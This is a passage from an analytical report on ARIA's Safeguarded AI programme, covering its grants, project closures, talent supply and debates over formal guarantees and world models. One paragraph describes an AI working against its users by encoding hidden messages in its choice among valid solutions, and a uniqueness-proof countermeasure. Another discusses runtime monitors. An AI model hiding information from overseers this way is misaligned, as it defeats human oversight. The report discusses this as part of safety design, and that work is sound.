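ARIA funded six sociotechnical teams, the most its plan allowed, for up to 18 months each. If they shared the full £3.4m, the average grant was about £567,000, more than three times the average theory grant.

They study, among other things, how to turn several people's views into one specification. Suppose a hospital wants the daily risk of an empty water tank to be at most 0.1 per cent, a factory would accept 0.3 per cent, and households would accept 0.5 per cent in return for lower bills. Averaging these gives a limit of 0.3 per cent, but the hospital could lower it to about 0.27 per cent by exaggerating and demanding zero risk. Using the middle value instead would keep the limit at 0.3 per cent, so the hospital would gain nothing by exaggerating. Economists who work on *mechanism design* look for rules with this property. Ammann also wants methods that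 work when people's attitudes to risk are only partly known, as is usual with real stakeholders.

Another part is trust between organisations. A regulator who receives a valid proof still needs to know that it applies to the controller the water company is actually running, and the company may not want to hand over a map of its network. Giacobbe, Berrang and Zhang's project on privacy-preserving verification addresses this kind of problem, and Ammann points to *zero-knowledge proofs*, which can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. This work needs cryptographers as well as the social scientists the call described.

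ARIA had set aside another £1m for a later phase that would evaluate the effects of Safeguarded AI systems on society. The November 2026 version of its programme page lists only one archived sociotechnical call, so the competition for this money doesn't seem to have taken place.

### The 22 theory projects

Universities lead 16 of the theory projects. The University of Oxford has three, University College London and Tallinn University of Technology have two each, and no other university has more than one. Other organisations lead four: Topos Research UK, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, Hashberg and ALTER. Corfield and Capucci lead the remaining two as independent researchers.

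Sixteen projects have British hosts. The others include two in Estonia, one in Italy and one at ALTER, an Israeli non-profit. ARIA does not list a country for the two independent researchers.

The table groups the projects by the kind of mathematics each mainly relies on, though ARIA itself doesn't sort them by skill. It also gives each project's status from ARIA's programme page of August 2026.

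| Main skill | Projects | Active | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category theory | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Probabilistic programming and uncertainty | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Certificates and neural-network verification | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Formalisms for world models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 15 | 7 |

Others could reasonably classify this work differently. For example, the table counts Zanasi and Sobocinski under probability, but they work with string diagrams, which come from category theory. About 12 of the 22 project descriptions draw on categories or string diagrams, so the programme supported more work using this mathematics than the first row suggests.

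ARIA gives no reasons for the seven closures. A copy of the page from 6 November 2025, about five weeks after the first phase was due to end, already shows the same seven as closed. The seven include three of the four projects at organisations outside universities. The fourth, at Topos Research UK, was still active, as were the projects of both independent researchers.

A team could also keep its project open and change the subject, as long as it discussed this with the Programme Director. Kavvos probably changed his subject this way. ARIA originally listed him as working on *two-dimensional Kripke semantics*, a way of giving meaning to logics about changing states, where each change comes with evidence for it. By November 2025, his project had its present title, Event Structures as World Models.

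### A second phase without a second call

According to the theory call, the second year would be more competitive. ARIA would decide in March 2025 whether to fund a second phase, with an estimated £1.9m for the 12 months from September 2025. Existing Creators would have to submit new proposals and compete with outsiders applying through a fresh call.

The first year was for exploring, and the second was for combining the results into a dissertation-length definition of the programme's languages. ARIA planned to appoint a single lead author for this definition. One applicant asked whether ARIA wanted an independent person from the start to explain everyone's methods. ARIA replied that it would wait until the second phase, because it expected the best candidate to stand out during the first. Anyone who wanted the job could still apply immediately, even without a research idea, by explaining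 how they would coordinate the others and write interim drafts.

Funding seems to have continued, because 15 projects were still active after September 2025. If ARIA divided the planned £1.9m equally among them, each received about £127,000. The open competition probably never happened. The archives on the June 2026 and November versions of ARIA's page list only the 2024 theory call.

ARIA doesn't name a lead author in its lists of Creators. Myers came closest to the role, but Baez reported that by late 2025 a group was doing the writing and most of the other teams were no longer part of the main project. An "active" project may therefore not be working on the common language.

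In May 2026, Ammann said the programme still aimed to deliver a reference definition, along with a library of results about how models combine. Myers's group was due to finish its 300-page text that September. ARIA's page for November doesn't mention a finished version.

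## What the awards show about the supply of people

ARIA made 22 theory awards, so at least 22 groups were willing to do this mathematics for its money. It's harder to say whether there are enough such people for guaranteed-safe AI, because ARIA hasn't published the number of applicants. The awards, the Creators' papers and the careers of ARIA's staff do give some evidence on four claims about the supply:

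- the experts exist but don't know one another's concepts;
- money can move them to safety problems;
- the scarce people are those who combine formal methods with machine learning, or who can found a secure laboratory;
- capable AI reduces the need for people who write proofs and increases the need for people who write and audit specifications.

### Do the experts know one another's work?

ARIA claimed in its theory call that the experts were in separate clusters, and hoped that a community of Creators would bring them together. If the claim is true, experts in different clusters should sometimes find that they have been studying the same thing under different names, and bringing them together should produce work that neither side would have done alone.

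Semanticists describe open choices with imprecise probability, while Kosoy's group uses infra-Bayesian hypotheses for the same idea. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) treats the two as alternative ways to build the same kind of model. In a paper that came out before ARIA had chosen its winners, Liell-Cock and Staton thanked Kosoy and her colleague for discussions, so the awards can't have caused the contact between the two groups.

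Joint papers since the awards are weaker evidence. The reading list in Ammann's thesis includes Capucci and Myers's paper on combining Lyapunov functions, but both are category theorists who work on the theory of systems. Abate and Giacobbe also publish together, but they were already doing so three years before the awards. The same list includes a 2021 paper they wrote with two others on training neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions.

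The methods in those two papers would work well together. The 2021 method could find a Lyapunov function for each of two connected machines, and Capucci and Myers's rule could then show whether the pair is stable. A paper that did both would need people from both clusters, and the reading list has no such paper. Hadzihasanovic in Tallinn and Lynch at Topos were due to build part of the shared software together, but they work in the same kind of mathematics.

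The best objection is that the clusters may be separate for good reasons. The theory teams met every quarter for a year, and then, according to Baez, Dalrymple let most of them choose their own direction. If unfamiliar concepts had been the only obstacle, a year of meetings should have reduced it. Perhaps a year was too short, or perhaps a single language for all these models would take most of its users more effort than it is worth to them.

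The mix of winners is also a poor guide to the mix of experts in the country. ARIA listed 11 themes it welcomed in the theory call, and at least six of them, including string diagrams and fibrations, come from category theory. It was open to other approaches, but about 12 of the 22 projects draw on categories or string diagrams, which is unsurprising given the list. If ARIA had put control theory and statistics at the top of the list, it would probably have attracted different people.

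### The same people in several places

ARIA mostly found its experts outside the group that invented the approach. The 2024 position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues) had 17 authors, and at least four of them have had a role in the programme. Dalrymple and Ammann ran it, Bengio became its Scientific Director, and Abate leads a theory project. Abate is the only one of the 17 among the project leads on ARIA's list of theory Creators.

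This is partly because nine of the other 13 authors worked at American universities and ARIA preferred British applicants. Even so, most of the theory leads came from outside the group that had argued for the approach in print.

Within Britain, some recipients have more than one award, so there are fewer separate groups than awards. Oxford leads three theory projects, and University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that it also leads two of the nine applications projects. Giacobbe and HASH each have awards in two areas.

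ARIA has also hired from the pool it funds, including Martínez Suñé from Oxford. According to ARIA's programme page, he helps run AISAR, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, so he may also add to the supply.

ARIA doesn't report where the leads of the seven closed projects went, but they haven't necessarily left the field. Master's project closed, yet Baez named her among the people building examples for the main project.

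The awards leave out people who could have contributed but chose not to. Baez stayed away because he feared misuse. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who knows both formal methods and machine learning, maintained Hypothesis, a tool with about a million users that tests Python programs by random search. In a comment under Ammann's reply, evidently his because others answer "Zac", he writes that he attended the workshop where the position paper took shape and was offered co-authorship. His name isn't on the paper, and he explains that he doesn't believe its core claims. The number of grants therefore doesn't show whether too few people are able to do the work or too few are convinced by the idea.

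### Did the money change anyone's subject?

ARIA required theory applicants to explain how their projects differed from what they would have done without its money. Any competent applicant can write such an explanation, including a researcher who plans to continue the same work on random processes with "safe AI" added to the title. Comparing a few Creators' earlier and later work is a better test of whether the money changed their research.

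| Creator | Earlier work | Later work for ARIA | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abate and Giacobbe | Neural networks as Lyapunov functions (2021) | Supermartingale certificates for temporal logic | A related method for a wider class of requirements |
| Bonchi | Laws for systems that mix chance and open choice (2018) | Distances between the behaviour of systems | An extension of his usual field |
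| Staton | Imprecise probability (May 2024) | Imprecise probability, then random systems that change over time | Little at first, because the new topic came before the award |
| Kavvos | Two-dimensional Kripke semantics | Event structures as world models | A new subject |

Kavvos is the best evidence for the claim that funding changes what researchers work on. After he won the award, when he had access to ARIA's problems and the other Creators, his mathematics changed from logics about changing states to events that can happen at the same time. The change therefore went beyond adding the label "as world models", which a sceptic could say is to be expected from a funded researcher.

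Staton's case suggests that ARIA may not have needed a grant to change what someone works on. He and Liell-Cock credit its workshops with raising the subject of imprecise probability, and a workshop costs far less than a two-year project. Abate and Giacobbe already worked on proofs about controllers, so they didn't have to change topic much.

Paying people to continue their usual work can be worthwhile if the programme needs that work, because the money can speed it up or persuade them to fit it to a common language. But it buys more hours from people who were already working on the problem, so it doesn't show that ARIA can recruit new ones. ARIA could learn more by looking at the applicants it rejected. If they published much the same work without the money, the awards probably changed few people's plans.

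A grant also shows only what someone will do for a given amount of money. The University of Oxford reported £682,000 for Staton's project, £234,000 for Abate's and £85,000 for Yoshida's. Staton's team had nine people, so its grant was about £76,000 per person over two years.

The cybersecurity projects get far more, about £2.75m each on average. If a team of four spends £1.4m of that on computing, the most ARIA expects, it still has about £340,000 per person for 15 months. These figures aren't salaries, because grants also pay for overheads and many academics work on them part-time. But they do suggest why the theory awards don't show how many mathematicians would leave their posts to verify an SSH server, since a professor can accept an £85,000 award and keep her job almost unchanged.

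### Formal methods together with machine learning

The claim that people skilled in both formal methods and AI are scarce has some support. ARIA set up a platform to help cybersecurity applicants find missing teammates. It also wants the eight projects to build lasting British expertise in combining the two fields, which suggests that Britain doesn't already have plenty.

The cancelled £18m award is weaker evidence about the supply of people than it seems, because the reason Dalrymple gave ARIA for the cancellation was the progress of ordinary frontier models. He reached this view before applications closed, so he can't have based it on the complete set of final proposals. He might have formed a poor impression of the first-phase teams in meetings with them, but he doesn't mention one.

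The cancellation is only weak evidence that there were no strong teams, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that strong teams existed or that they didn't. Given the speed of AI progress, she thinks ARIA would have cancelled with probability 0.75 if they existed and 0.9 if they didn't. Learning of the cancellation should raise her probability that there were no strong teams from 50 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.75), or about 55 per cent.

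Even a clear lack of good bids would not have shown whether researchers or founders were scarce, because applicants had to be able to do the research and also set up a secure non-profit. Someone might be excellent at the research and have no wish to found an institution.

The cybersecurity awards are evidence against a general shortage of skilled people, because ARIA found more blue teams worth funding than it had planned for. Small teams can evidently combine the necessary skills, even if few individuals have all of them. But these teams can use general models that other companies have trained, whereas the cancelled laboratory would have had to do much of the training itself. Their success therefore doesn't show that ARIA could have staffed the laboratory, and nobody has tested whether Britain has people who could start one.

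### Less proving, more specifying

In her case for better interfaces, Ammann argued that once machines handle the proofs, people mainly need to audit the specifications and assumptions. She wants a small human team to be able to direct and check a much larger group of AI agents.

In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Lahiri of Microsoft Research makes a similar case about ordinary software. He calls the difference between what a user wants and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that AI makes this gap far larger by writing so much code. He proposes turning the user's intent into specifications that a machine can check, with as much rigour as the situation requires.

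Suppose a user asks a program to "remove the duplicates from this list". That request can be specified in different ways. If the list is 3, 3, 5, the user might want "3, 5" or just "5", and one test with that list settles which. A full specification would say that the output must contain every number in the input exactly once and nothing else. A program could still meet it and return 5, 3, so someone has to ask whether the order matters. A third option is to use a small language designed for one kind of task, from which software can generate correct code automatically.

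Making proofs quicker to write will increase the demand for specifications only if people verify more software. Suppose a component now takes 10 weeks of proof work and 2 weeks of specification work. If AI reduces the proof work to 1 week and a company responds by verifying five components instead of one, its proof work falls from 10 weeks to 5, while its specification work rises from 2 weeks to 10. If the company still verifies only one, its specification work stays at 2 weeks.

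The best objection is that AI can write specifications too. Lahiri cites early research in which AI-generated postconditions (statements of what must be true when a piece of code finishes) caught real bugs that earlier methods had missed. If AI also cut the specification work in the example by four-fifths, the company would need the same 2 weeks as before, even with five components. Someone would still have to decide whether the statements matched what the users wanted, but that could be quick for simple software.

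Writing a specification is harder when the AI that produces the solution might be working against its users. The AI could hide a message in its choice between several correct answers. If 1,024 pump schedules all meet the specification, its choice of one can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give that answer or decline to answer, which carries one bit. A person trained only to prove what others have specified might not think to add this requirement.

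ARIA's spending gives this claim mixed support. ARIA funds the six sociotechnical teams, but it dropped the second phase of the applications, which would have paid people to model real industries. It still wants proof engineers in its cybersecurity teams, so it evidently doesn't think AI has replaced them yet.

### How far can anyone trust a world model?

The strongest published doubts about formal guarantees concern the world model on which the proof depends. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires this model to cover all future effects of the AI and its surroundings that are relevant to the specification. A proof cannot show that the model does this, because the proof assumes the model. Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach therefore moves the problem without solving it. He would rather people spent the time listing possible threats and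 directly assessing how serious each one is.

If engineers have proved that a system's risk of an accident is at most 0.2 per cent when their model is right, but are only 95 per cent sure that the model leaves out nothing important, the overall risk could be as high as about 5.2 per cent. This assumes the worst case, in which every important omission leads to an accident.

| Confidence in the model | Risk limit proved | Highest overall risk |
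|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Halving the proved risk hardly changes the total risk, while greater confidence in the model reduces the total by about three-quarters. For a system like this, another good modeller would be more useful than another good prover.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson describes how engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They showed that the software was free of certain internal faults, but proved nothing about the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. At those rates, perfect software would have reduced failures from about 50 in every 100 missions to about 40.

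Dickson thinks the threats that matter most are even harder to model. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the body's roughly 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs but sees much less evidence that it will help with models and specifications. If he is right, Ammann's prediction about which skills will matter is correct, but AI won't do much to supply those skills.

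Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. Nobody would have to predict how often a patient will cough. The check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but it would err on the side of caution. She admits that such a check is too hard for current technology.

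Her example also shows how an auditor could catch a bad specification. Dickson points out that someone could insert a harmful DNA sequence directly into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. "Can't enter a human cell by itself" is therefore a weaker requirement than "harmless". A proof engineer could prove the weaker statement without noticing the difference, which a biologist might see at once.

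Both sides appeal to civil engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent. Dickson answers that structural engineers produce estimates, and that nobody has strong guarantees of the kind he thinks the position paper promises. He overstates what the paper requires, since its definition includes bounds on probability and even estimates that become reliable only with enough computation. But engineers learned which bridge models to trust partly from bridge collapses, and people would not want to learn about dangerous AI from similar failures.

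Ammann also relies on runtime monitors and backup controllers. In his comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes monitoring but says it would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee always depended on the model being accurate, and a monitor checks that. It does support another commenter's argument that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name. A monitor also can't prevent harm that happens before anyone can react.

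Software avoids some of these problems. In the discussion of Dickson's post, one commenter thinks engineers could prove that a program resists attacks, but sees no way to prove that it will never harm anything else. The program might send a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every way the rest of the world could break. ARIA's cybersecurity projects mostly attempt the easier task of proving that a component behaves as it should under attack. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be valuable, but he doesn't consider it an AI safety agenda by itself.

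Even a perfect proof is useful only if it describes the machine being used. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that her DNA synthesiser matches the one in the proof, with no hidden wiring or manufacturing faults. Ammann would use cryptography and self-reporting hardware to tie the certificate to a particular system, and she accepts that people would then have to trust the hardware. Somebody would have to open the machine and inspect it, which neither a mathematician nor a language model could do alone.
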